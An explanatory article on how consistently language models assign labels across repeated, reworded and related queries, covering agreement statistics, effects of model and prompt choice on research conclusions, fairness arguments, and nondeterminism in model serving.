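# Consistency of language-model classifications across related queries

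## How a language model turns one record into several labels

A language model classifies consistently to the extent that it gives matching labels to queries that should receive them. The queries may be the same question asked twice or phrased in two ways, questions about two nearly identical cases, or several questions about one case whose answers depend on each other. Social scientists have long run similar checks on people by testing whether human coders sort the same documents into the same categories.

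A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which text comes next. Researchers increasingly use such models for labeling work that teams of human coders used to do. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in business strategy research, where models now label business plans, investor pitches and company disclosures. The paper treats the model as a measuring instrument that should pass the same reliability checks as a human coder.

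A record is the input to classify, a set of named fields with values. An indicator is a question about a record with a fixed list of permitted labels. The codebook contains the written definitions and rules for when each label applies.

### The incident example

In the running example, which is invented, a water company logs an incident with five fields: sector (water supply), system (pump controller, unit 3), people affected (1,200), injuries (0) and duration (5 hours). Four indicators apply to the incident.

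| Indicator | Permitted labels | Codebook rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | yes, no | "Yes" if the incident injured anyone or cut off an essential service for a prolonged period |
| Severity | none, minor, serious | "Serious" if the incident injured anyone or the harm was widespread; "minor" for other harm; "none" without harm |
| Reportable | yes, no | "Yes" for every serious incident and for any that lasted over 24 hours |
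| Priority | low, medium, high | Follows from severity |

Three constraints link the four indicators. Severity is "none" exactly when harm is "no". A serious incident is always reportable, but so are some minor ones, such as one that lasted two days. Priority is high if the incident is serious, medium if it is minor, and low otherwise. The indicators have two, three, two and three labels, which would allow 36 combinations without the constraints and allow five with them.

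The codebook does not define "prolonged" or "widespread", so either word may or may not apply when 1,200 people have no water for five hours. Camuffo and colleagues argue that when a rubric leaves gaps like these, a model substitutes surface features of the text for what the researcher meant to measure.

### From text to label

A program first assembles one long text. Camuffo and colleagues represent it as a concatenation of the instructions or rubric, any background, the question, the item to classify and the permitted labels. The task design covers every choice about how the program asks for the labels, including wording, order, format, batching, and whether it collects the four answers in one call or several. The model receives the text as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Only the text itself can mark the codebook as binding or the unit number as irrelevant.

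For the next position in the sequence, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting the user can often choose. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with three candidate words that score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. If the candidates are "minor", "serious" and "none", their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Halving the temperature sharpens them to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, while doubling it flattens them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19.

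A decoding rule then picks a token. A greedy decoder takes the most probable one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a sampling decoder may pick another, because the others still have some probability. With sampling at temperature 1, about one run in three would label the pump incident something other than "minor". At 0.5, it would be about one in seven. Temperature never changes which token is most probable, so the greedy choice is the same at every setting. Greedy decoding is usually called "temperature zero", but it does not guarantee identical output, because the way a server batches its requests can shift the scores slightly.

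A label may also take several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), SUPPORTS splits into three tokens and REFUTES into two. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. In rare cases, the label with the most probable first token is not the most probable label overall. Suppose one label's first token has probability 0.50 and the rest of the label then has probability 0.70, for a total of 0.35. If another label's first token has probability 0.40 and the rest is certain to follow, its total is 0.40. Greedy decoding still produces the first label, because it selects the most probable token at each step.

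The model outputs text, which a program has to match to a permitted label, and this matching can fail. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 sometimes answered with a sentence about the environment where the prompt required a numeric code. The model appeared much less stable with such answers included than after the researchers filtered them out. Anyone with access to the token probabilities can avoid parsing. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, computed the average log-probability of the tokens in each permitted answer and applied the softmax to those values, so every query produced a valid answer.

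### Why a narrow lead is easily lost

The margin of a label is its probability minus the runner-up's. In the example, "minor" has a margin of 0.66 minus 0.24, or 0.42. The movement between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute changes. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) prove in *Same Text, Different Prediction* that a leading label keeps its place if its margin is more than twice the movement, because the leading label can lose at most the amount of the movement and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount. Displacing "minor" therefore takes a movement of at least 21 percentage points. If "minor" led "serious" by 0.51 to 0.49, a movement of one point could be enough.

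Under the bound, a narrow margin allows the label to change but does not force it to. The bound also covers only the most probable label, so a decoder that samples can return a different label even when the probabilities have not changed. Kasa and colleagues ran their experiments on small classifiers trained for one task, not on prompted language models, but the inequality holds for any list of probabilities.

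In two studies of language models, the choices with the smallest score margins changed most often. Yu and colleagues made small spelling edits to French questions and sorted the originally correct answers of six open models by margin. In every model, the quarter of answers with the smallest margins turned wrong most often. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) compared the token choices of one very small model when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of choices with the smallest score gaps.

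The probability a model gives an answer can vary widely across identical prompts. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same forced choice between two business plans a hundred times. The probability of plan A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Greedy decoding, which selects the most probable option, would have returned A every time. If the probability had varied by the same amount around 0.55, the answer would have switched between A and B.

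Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Kasa and colleagues note that a single different token early in a text affects every token after it. One run's reasoning may therefore make "minor" nearly certain by the time the model reaches the label, while another's makes "serious" nearly certain. The margin at the last token is then wide in both runs, so it doesn't show whether the model is consistent. The useful measure is the share of complete runs that end in each label.

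### Four kinds of consistency

A run is one execution of a fixed model and prompt on a record. *Repeatability* is agreement between runs when nothing the user controls has changed. The company sends the pump record twice with the same prompt and gets "minor", then "serious". This is called a flip, which is a change of label between any two compared queries.

*Wording invariance* means that the model gives the same label when the question or the record is expressed differently but means the same thing. It fails if, for example, changing the duration field from "5 hours" to "300 minutes" changes the harm label from "yes" to "no".

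A system has *local stability* if its labels change between nearly identical records only when a relevant fact changes. A second incident matches the pump record except that the controller is unit 4. No rule in the codebook uses unit numbers, so a different label would violate local stability. A change from no injuries to one injury is relevant, and severity should change to "serious". A system that left it at "minor" would be wrong under the codebook, but it would not violate local stability.

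The labels given to one record are *coherent* if they break none of the constraints, which can be checked without a second query. Labeling a record "no" for harm and "minor" for severity breaks a constraint, even if the model gives the same two labels every time.

A system can have any one of these properties without the others. Showing this takes a little care, because random answers blur the comparisons. Suppose a system answers "yes" with probability 0.7 under either of two phrasings. Two answers will differ 42% of the time, but that is exactly how often two repeats of one phrasing differ, and the rewording has done nothing. For wording invariance and local stability the fair comparison is therefore between the odds of each label, not between single answers. With that settled, four deliberately silly programs make the point:

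- One computes each label separately from the exact characters of the input. The same text always gets the same labels. An extra space or a new unit number scrambles them, and most of the resulting combinations are forbidden.
- Another picks at random among the five allowed combinations, with odds that depend on the exact characters. It is always coherent and has none of the other properties.
- A program that works out the facts in the record, assigns arbitrary odds to each distinct set of facts and draws every label separately has wording invariance alone. "300 minutes" and "5 hours" get the same odds, while unit 3 and unit 4 do not.
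- Local stability alone takes a program whose odds depend on the relevant facts and on the phrasing, again with a separate draw for every label.

At the other extreme, a program that labels every record "no", "none", "no" and "low" has all four properties and is useless.

### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of records on which two sets of labels match. It is easy to read but hard to compare across indicators because the agreement expected by chance varies, as Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Two coders who pick labels uniformly at random agree half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three, so chance agreement is higher for harm than for severity. Chance agreement also depends on prevalence, the share of records that receive a given label. If two coders each give the same label to a random 95% of records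 and the other label to the rest, they will agree on 90.5% of records by chance.

Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement to expect if the two sets of labels were unrelated but each kept its own proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. Take two runs of the harm indicator on 100 records:

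| | Run B: no | Run B: yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: no | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Run A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The runs agree on 90 records. Each run labels 90% of records "no" and 10% "yes", so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), about 0.44.

The gap between 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.44 comes from prevalence. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes this table among its test cases, along with others that have the same 90% agreement. When both runs give "no" on 70 records and "yes" on 20, and all ten flips go the same way, kappa is 0.74. When both give "no" on 90 and never agree on a "yes", kappa is −0.05. Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox, and it continues to appear in recent studies. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a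 weighted kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa fell to zero on some samples because one annotator had used a single label throughout. When one run gives every record the same label, observed agreement always equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero. If both runs give every record that same label, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

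The low kappa still reflects real disagreement. In the worked case, only half of the records that run A labels "yes" get a "yes" from run B, and for an indicator meant to find harm, those are the records that matter. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.88 for the same table, which obscures this disagreement. Calculating agreement separately for each label, a method Shankar and Bangdiwala trace to Cicchetti and Feinstein, shows it directly, with 94% for "no" and 50% for "yes". Reports should at least give the raw percentage agreement alongside kappa, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does.

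Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two runs. Each record's score is the share of pairs of runs that agree. If four runs out of five give "yes", six of the ten pairs agree, so the score is 0.6. The average score over all records replaces observed agreement in the formula, and chance agreement is calculated from the label proportions of all runs pooled. Because of this pooling, Artstein and Poesio class the statistic as a generalisation of an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than of Cohen's kappa. Pooling suits repeated runs of one model on one prompt because the runs don't differ systematically in how often they give each label.

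Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it for any number of coders, for data with gaps, and for ordered labels, where larger differences count more. It can therefore be used when some outputs failed to parse, and it can penalise a flip from "none" to "serious" more than one from "minor" to "serious". Alpha pools the labels and adjusts for sample size, so it does not exactly equal Cohen's kappa even for two coders and complete data, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, equates the two in that case. In the worked case, alpha is 0.447 and kappa is 0.444. The gap widens when the two sets of labels have different proportions.

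Barrie and colleagues use alpha to measure repeatability and wording invariance separately. In most of their twelve tasks, alpha averaged above 0.8 over 30 runs of the same prompt. In some tasks, it fell quickly when they paraphrased the prompt, even mildly.

None of these statistics measures coherence. Alpha evaluates one variable at a time, as Krippendorff points out, and so do the kappas. Two runs that both label every harmless incident "minor" agree perfectly on harm and severity, yet every one of those records breaks a constraint. The measure of coherence is a count of the records whose labels break a constraint.

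## Why inconsistent labels matter

People add labels up, for example to see whether harm is more common in water incidents than in energy incidents. They also act on individual labels, for example by investigating every incident labeled "serious". Flips may cancel out in a total, but a single flip can still lead to a company being investigated.

### Totals and correlations

The measurement argument is about what happens when analysts add labels up:

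1. Analysts calculate totals and correlations from labels.
2. The labels depend partly on choices that the codebook leaves open, such as the model and the wording of the question.
3. The totals and correlations therefore depend on those choices too.
4. A result that another reasonable choice would have changed is weak evidence about the records.

Step 3 needs care because flips can cancel out. Suppose that 30% of water incidents and 10% of energy incidents caused harm, and that a model flips a random tenth of the harm labels in each sector. The measured shares become 34% and 18%. Both move toward one half, so the gap between the sectors shrinks from 20 points to 16, and collecting more records would not restore the lost 4 points.

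Errors concentrated in one group can distort an estimate more than a larger number of random errors. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patients, about half of them on a new drug whose true effect on the log-odds of an adverse reaction was 1.0. When they flipped 15% of the reaction labels at random, the estimated effect was 0.62. A labeler with 93.6% accuracy that mostly missed reactions among patients on the new drug produced an estimate of 0.37. Another, with 93.8% accuracy, mostly missed reactions among the other patients and produced an estimate of 1.43.

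Yang and Wang then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight models. One study was a trial of a reading program, where human scoring of pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35, so the estimated benefit was positive with every model but varied in size. The other study had found that Russian state television was more likely to link officials to good economic news than to bad. Labels from two of the eight models supported the opposite conclusion. Only the model differed between these analyses, so they show the effect of choosing a model, not of rewording or repeating a question.

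### LLM hacking

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested the measurement argument on a much larger scale. "LLM hacking" is their term for reaching a wrong conclusion, deliberately or accidentally, because of how one configured the language model. The name comes from p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant.

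The researchers collected 37 labeling tasks from 21 social science datasets. In one task, the labeler decides whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labeled the texts using greedy decoding and five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts (such as Conservative manifestos) than in another (such as Labour manifestos). They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A combination failed if its labels led to a different conclusion than the human labels did about whether there was a statistically significant difference, or about its direction.

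| Failure | GPT-4o, average over prompts | At least one combination of model and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where human labels show none | 26% | 94% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 98% |
| Finds the opposite difference | 4% | 68% |

The first row covers hypotheses where the human labels show no significant difference, and the other two rows cover the rest. When both kinds of hypothesis get equal weight, GPT-4o led to a wrong conclusion 31% of the time. The smallest models did so about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% for labels assigned at random. When GPT-4o found a real difference in the right direction, its estimate of the size was off by about 40% on average.

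The 31% figure doesn't measure inconsistency, because a model that led to the same wrong conclusion under every prompt would add to it as much as one whose conclusions varied. The last column of the table is a more direct measure. For hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination gave the right conclusion in 99% of cases, and at least one gave the wrong conclusion in 94%. The conclusion therefore depended on the choice of combination in at least 93% of cases. That column includes models far too weak for careful work, but even with only the seven best models, a researcher could have produced a false difference in 70% of cases and hidden a real one in 68%.

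Other features of the study's design also limit what can be concluded from it. The team generated the hypotheses by splitting the datasets on keywords or on information such as the author's sex, so most of them are not published conclusions. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, dates from 2024. The yes-or-no threshold for significance also makes some changes look larger than they are. The false-positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses close to the threshold, where changing a few labels can change whether a result counts as significant.

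Wording can change labels. Camuffo and colleagues found that restructuring the clauses of a prompt shifted its results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings. In Baumann and colleagues' statistical model of which analyses went wrong, features of the prompt accounted for under 1% of the explained variance, but that figure may understate the effect of wording. The only prompt features they included were whether the prompt gave examples and how detailed it was. They also held accuracy fixed, so if a wording made the labels less accurate, that would have been counted as an effect of accuracy.

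Researchers can correct their estimates with a sample of human labels. In the same tests, this brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

### Would human coders do better?

One objection to the measurement argument is that it holds models to a standard people don't meet. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that two trained coders using the same codebook will label texts differently, and that one coder would probably change some labels after a year. They also criticize an earlier study for comparing several models with a single pool of human coders, since one pool will vary less.

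*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the best evidence for this objection. Its three authors, all doctoral students, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. They and 13 models labeled the texts independently with the same codebooks. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the humans' alpha with each other was only 0.28, and the same models had alphas with them between 0.29 and 0.44. Models also tended to disagree with each other about the texts that divided the humans. Two random models differed on roughly 9% of the texts where the humans were unanimous and on roughly 26% of the rest.

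These are comparisons of labels. Nakamura and colleagues did not rerun the 14 studies to see whether the conclusions hold, so their results are compatible with those of Baumann and colleagues. They did rerun one regression, on which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They reviewed 200 random passages and judged that 24 could reasonably take either label. They used disagreement between models to estimate which other passages were ambiguous, then calculated the lowest and highest results that defensible labels could produce. An estimated effect could be positive or negative depending on those labels. Yang (2025), describing a separate project that relabeled political science data with language models, also reported that rerunning the original analyses often changed their conclusions.

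Nakamura and colleagues also tested how much the prompt matters by switching six components on and off, including the role given to the model, the definition of the topic, the classification rules and the wording of the labels. They ran all 64 combinations on seven open models. In six of the models, two prompts picked at random gave different labels for 4% to 11% of the texts where the humans agreed, and for 11% to 24% of those where they didn't. Mistral 7B, the oldest model, was about equally unstable on both groups of texts. Including the classification rules improved agreement with the humans the most, by about three percentage points.

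The authors interpret ambiguity in the texts and codebooks as a shared source of disagreement for people and models. That seems right, but it doesn't explain all of the disagreement. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the three coders were unanimous on 565 of 700 texts. Prompts disagree less often on these texts than on the others, but the texts are so common that they account for more than half of the disagreement between prompts in every model. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the question is vaguer when a prompt omits the classification rules. The rest looks like instability on cases that people find clear.

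The objection therefore shows that human labels aren't stable, but it doesn't make the totals reliable. If a count of harmful incidents depends on how someone interprets "prolonged", the count is uncertain whether a person or a model does the labeling. A better codebook sometimes helps. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and agreement between the humans rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

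### Equal treatment

Suppose two water companies each have a five-hour pump failure that cuts off water to 1,200 people. One records the duration as "5 hours" and the other as "300 minutes". A model labels the first incident "minor" and the second "serious", so only the second company has to report its incident.

The equal-treatment argument against inconsistent labels is that cases should be treated alike unless they differ in a relevant way. Under the codebook, the unit of time is not a relevant difference. Since the label determines the treatment, the two incidents should have the same label. The same reasoning applies to patients and benefit claimants, who may have much more to lose.

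A skeptic can answer that equality adds nothing here. Each company is entitled to the label the codebook supports. If one of the labels is wrong, the problem is the error, and if both are right, they already match. A system could also satisfy the principle by mislabeling both incidents in the same way.

This answer works only if the codebook supports exactly one label. Because "widespread" is undefined, "minor" and "serious" are both defensible labels for the pump incidents, and neither company can complain of a mistake. The second company can still complain that it faces a duty the first escaped on the same facts. Cases with more than one defensible label may be common. The three coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study disagreed on 395 of 1,400 texts, although some of those disagreements were presumably due to coders' mistakes.

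Random flips are a harder case for the argument because a model that labels every incident of this kind "serious" with probability 0.3 gives both companies the same odds, which could be called equal treatment. Lotteries can be a fair way to share out something scarce, such as a limited number of inspections, but labels aren't scarce, and a regulator can require both companies to report or neither. Sensitivity to wording is worse than a lottery in one respect, because if the model reliably responds to "300 minutes" with the harsher label, companies that write durations in minutes are always at a disadvantage.

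### Arbitrary decisions at scale

Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, reject the idea that arbitrariness is always a moral problem. Their argument has three steps:

1. Human decision-makers each have their own criteria, some of them arbitrary. One isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it misclassifies.
2. A single automated system can replace thousands of these people. If many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, one person may get the same arbitrary result from all of them.
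3. Arbitrary exclusion from many opportunities is a moral concern, even if no single exclusion would be.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of sound applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given sound applicant is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one model that makes the same mistakes every time, the chance is one in ten. Sound applicants get one wrongful rejection on average in both cases, but with the shared model, every lender rejects the same tenth of them.

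Some kinds of consistency can be harmful because a perfectly uniform system repeats its mistakes on everyone they apply to. If a model applies "prolonged" only to outages of more than 24 hours, it will label every five-hour outage harmless, and repeated runs will give the same label.

Switching to another model may help only partly. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that models from different developers share blind spots because they are trained on overlapping text. But Yang and Wang found that pairs of high-scoring models gave different answers on 16% to 38% of the questions in a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Institutions that use different models would therefore share some errors but not all.

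Creel and Hellman's claim that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone is the weakest point in their argument, at least for public bodies. A rejected borrower can try another lender, but there is usually only one regulator or benefits office. Many people also think that officials owe everyone a decision based on reasons. Creel and Hellman allow that arbitrariness matters in special circumstances, and a defender could count a public monopoly among them. A person rejected by a single office that controls every opportunity is in much the same position as a borrower rejected by ten lenders that all use the same model.

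Flips within an institution are still undesirable. The borrower is better off because the lenders err independently, but a flip inside one office helps only those who can apply again. Uniform mistakes are also easier to fix. Someone who discovers that the model misreads "prolonged" can find and correct all the affected records together, but has to find random mistakes one at a time.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

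In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, used a language model to sort US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the prompt. He instructed the model to label contracts "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation, unless they directly supported patient care.

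Roberts and Coleman, in *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to "Munch" Contracts*, describe how the model flagged a contract for internet service, which the department needs. They blame unclear and conflicting instructions. According to an investigation that Truthout republished, the model also misread contract values, listing more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000.

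Lavingia told ProPublica, the news organization behind the investigation, that he put the "munchable" contracts at the top of a list and passed it on, and that people reviewed every contract before it was canceled. Many people inside the department said they could not tell who made the final decisions. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655 contracts canceled by the department, but that number does not show how many contracts the model mislabeled.

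These findings are evidence that the tool made errors, but not that it was inconsistent. None of them comes from comparing two answers about the same contract, or the labels of two contracts that were alike in every relevant way. The repeated $34 million figure looks more like a uniform mistake than a random one. The prompt could still have led to inconsistent labels, since "directly supporting patient care" does not settle whether a hospital's internet connection qualifies. Someone would have to run the same contracts through the tool again to find out whether the labels changed.

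## Asking the same question again

If two identical requests return different labels for the pump incident, the program may have picked tokens at random, the server may have added the same numbers in a different order and rounded differently, or the provider may have replaced the model between requests. Users can often switch off random sampling, but few control a server's arithmetic, and a provider can replace a model without telling them.

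### Random sampling

In the earlier example, the model labels the pump incident "minor" with probability 0.66 at temperature 1 and 0.86 at temperature 0.5. The chance that at least nine of ten runs agree is about 10% at temperature 1 and about 60% at temperature 0.5.

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) applied this nine-out-of-ten test to open models. They asked each question in MMLU-Redux, a set of four-choice general knowledge questions, ten times at each of three temperatures. The table shows the share of questions that passed. "B" stands for billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

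| Model | Temperature 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The medium-sized models were far more repeatable than the small ones. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current small models may do better. Repeatable answers were often wrong. At temperature 0.3, DeepSeek 7B gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on 33% of the questions. Raising the temperature makes the test stricter, because only an answer with a very high probability still passes. Llama 3 8B was right on 81% of the questions that passed at 0.3 and on 94% of the few that passed at 1.0.

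Greedy decoding avoids random sampling, but not every provider offers it. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting. Some providers let users set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The same seed produces the same token only if the model's probabilities are also the same.

### Temperature zero

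Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran an early systematic test of how much greedy decoding varies. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Their measure, the total agreement rate, is the share of questions on which all N runs agree:

TAR@N = questions with N matching outputs / all questions

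The version for raw text, TARr@N, requires every character to match. The version for parsed answers, TARa@N, is the relevant one for classification and treats "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" as the same. When GPT-4o had to pick the humorous edit of a band or film title, its ten texts were never all identical, but its ten answers all matched on 95% of questions. On college mathematics, the texts were again never all identical, and the answers all matched on only 50% of questions.

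Total agreement falls as the number of runs grows, so a rate is hard to interpret unless that number is reported with it. If every record gets its usual label 99% of the time, ten runs will all agree on about 90% of records, but a hundred runs will all agree on only 37%. Total agreement is also stricter than the pairwise agreement behind Fleiss' kappa. If one run in ten disagrees with the rest, the record's score drops from 1 to 0, although 80% of the pairs of runs still agree.

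Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. Atil and colleagues also report that Mixtral's best possible accuracy on college mathematics was 75% and its worst possible accuracy was 3%. They calculated these figures by taking the best or worst of the ten answers to each question, so individual runs may not have reached either one.

Most of the models ran on other companies' servers, so the researchers could only speculate about why the results varied. One clue was that Llama 3 8B gave deterministic results when they ran it on their own machines, without the techniques that servers use to handle many requests quickly.

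### From a rounding difference to a different label

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives the same result. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 8 to 1,230 gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

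The order usually varies with the batch, the group of requests that the server processes together. Many people had assumed that it varies because a graphics chip has many cores that finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025 that this is mostly wrong. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip gives results identical to the last bit.

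In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain the effect using the example of a chip with two processing units that must add four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, one unit computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the chip adds the results. If there are four requests, both units already have enough work, so each adds all four numbers of a request one after another. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

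A label can change as a result:

1. The batch size changes, and with it the order of some additions.
2. The rounding differences carry through the model's calculations and slightly shift the scores of the candidate tokens.
3. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their order, and the greedy decoder picks the other one.
4. The new token becomes part of the text, so every later token depends on it.

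*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) recorded a case in which one score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and two tokens swapped ranks. In the 16-bit number format used, 0.125 is the smallest step between scores of that size. Suppose "minor" leads "serious" by one such step and no other label is close. Their probabilities are then about 53% and 47%, and the label flips if each score moves one step toward the other. In the pump example, "minor" leads by a full point, so a shift this small could not displace it. If the model reasons before it answers, however, the near-tie may come much earlier, as it did in the *BlockLock* case, at the 280th token.

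Batch size is also not the only cause of variation. In this case, Qi and colleagues sent one request at a time, and the variation came from the default software for attention, the step in which a model combines information from different tokens. Disabling that software made the repeated runs identical.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, a thousand times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

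Both birthplaces are correct, and a program that extracted only the state would have found no difference between them. Long texts also have many more places to diverge than a one-word label. For shorter outputs, Qi and colleagues report that changing the batch altered two commands in a set of 188 requests that asked a model for a structured command to another program.

To fix the problem, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that each sum follows the same order regardless of batch size. All thousand texts then matched, but processing was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a thousand requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary server, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with improved attention code.

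### Deterministic serving in 2026

Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% with the same approach in SGLang, a program for running models on servers. It recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. vLLM, another such program, still describes its version as a beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version required recent NVIDIA chips. Both programs can also reproduce seeded sampling above temperature zero.

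The slowdown can be much greater for large models. Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order of every sum reduced the number of requests a server could handle by up to 74%. Newer methods keep the fast arithmetic and control the batch instead. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. It handled 15% to 324% more work than servers that fix the order of every sum.

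Qi and colleagues fix the size of the batch and the space each request occupies in it. In tests with four requests at a time, this made vLLM 5% to 7% slower than normal, while vLLM's own deterministic mode more than doubled the time. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text quickly, checks it and redoes any part that fails. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need determinism.

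These guarantees apply to one fixed setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, number format or the software that does the arithmetic. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic is not enough, because the output can also depend on how the server splits prompts and which stored results it reuses.

Customers of a commercial service cannot install these fixes themselves. OpenAI describes its seed setting as "best effort" and does not guarantee determinism. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the reported server configuration match.

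Deterministic serving returns the same label every time the same query is asked, but it does not widen a narrow margin between labels. If "minor" and "serious" are almost tied, a slight rewording may still flip the label.

### Counting correct runs

When reference labels exist, researchers often count correct runs instead of matching ones. Suppose a model labels a record n times and is right c times. Then pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k the chance that all k are:

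pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. If a model labels a record correctly in five of six runs, the record's pass@1 is 5/6, or 0.83. Any four of the six runs include a correct one, so pass@4 is 1. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four runs, and C(5, 4) = 5 of them contain only correct runs, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 0.33.

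| Correct runs out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

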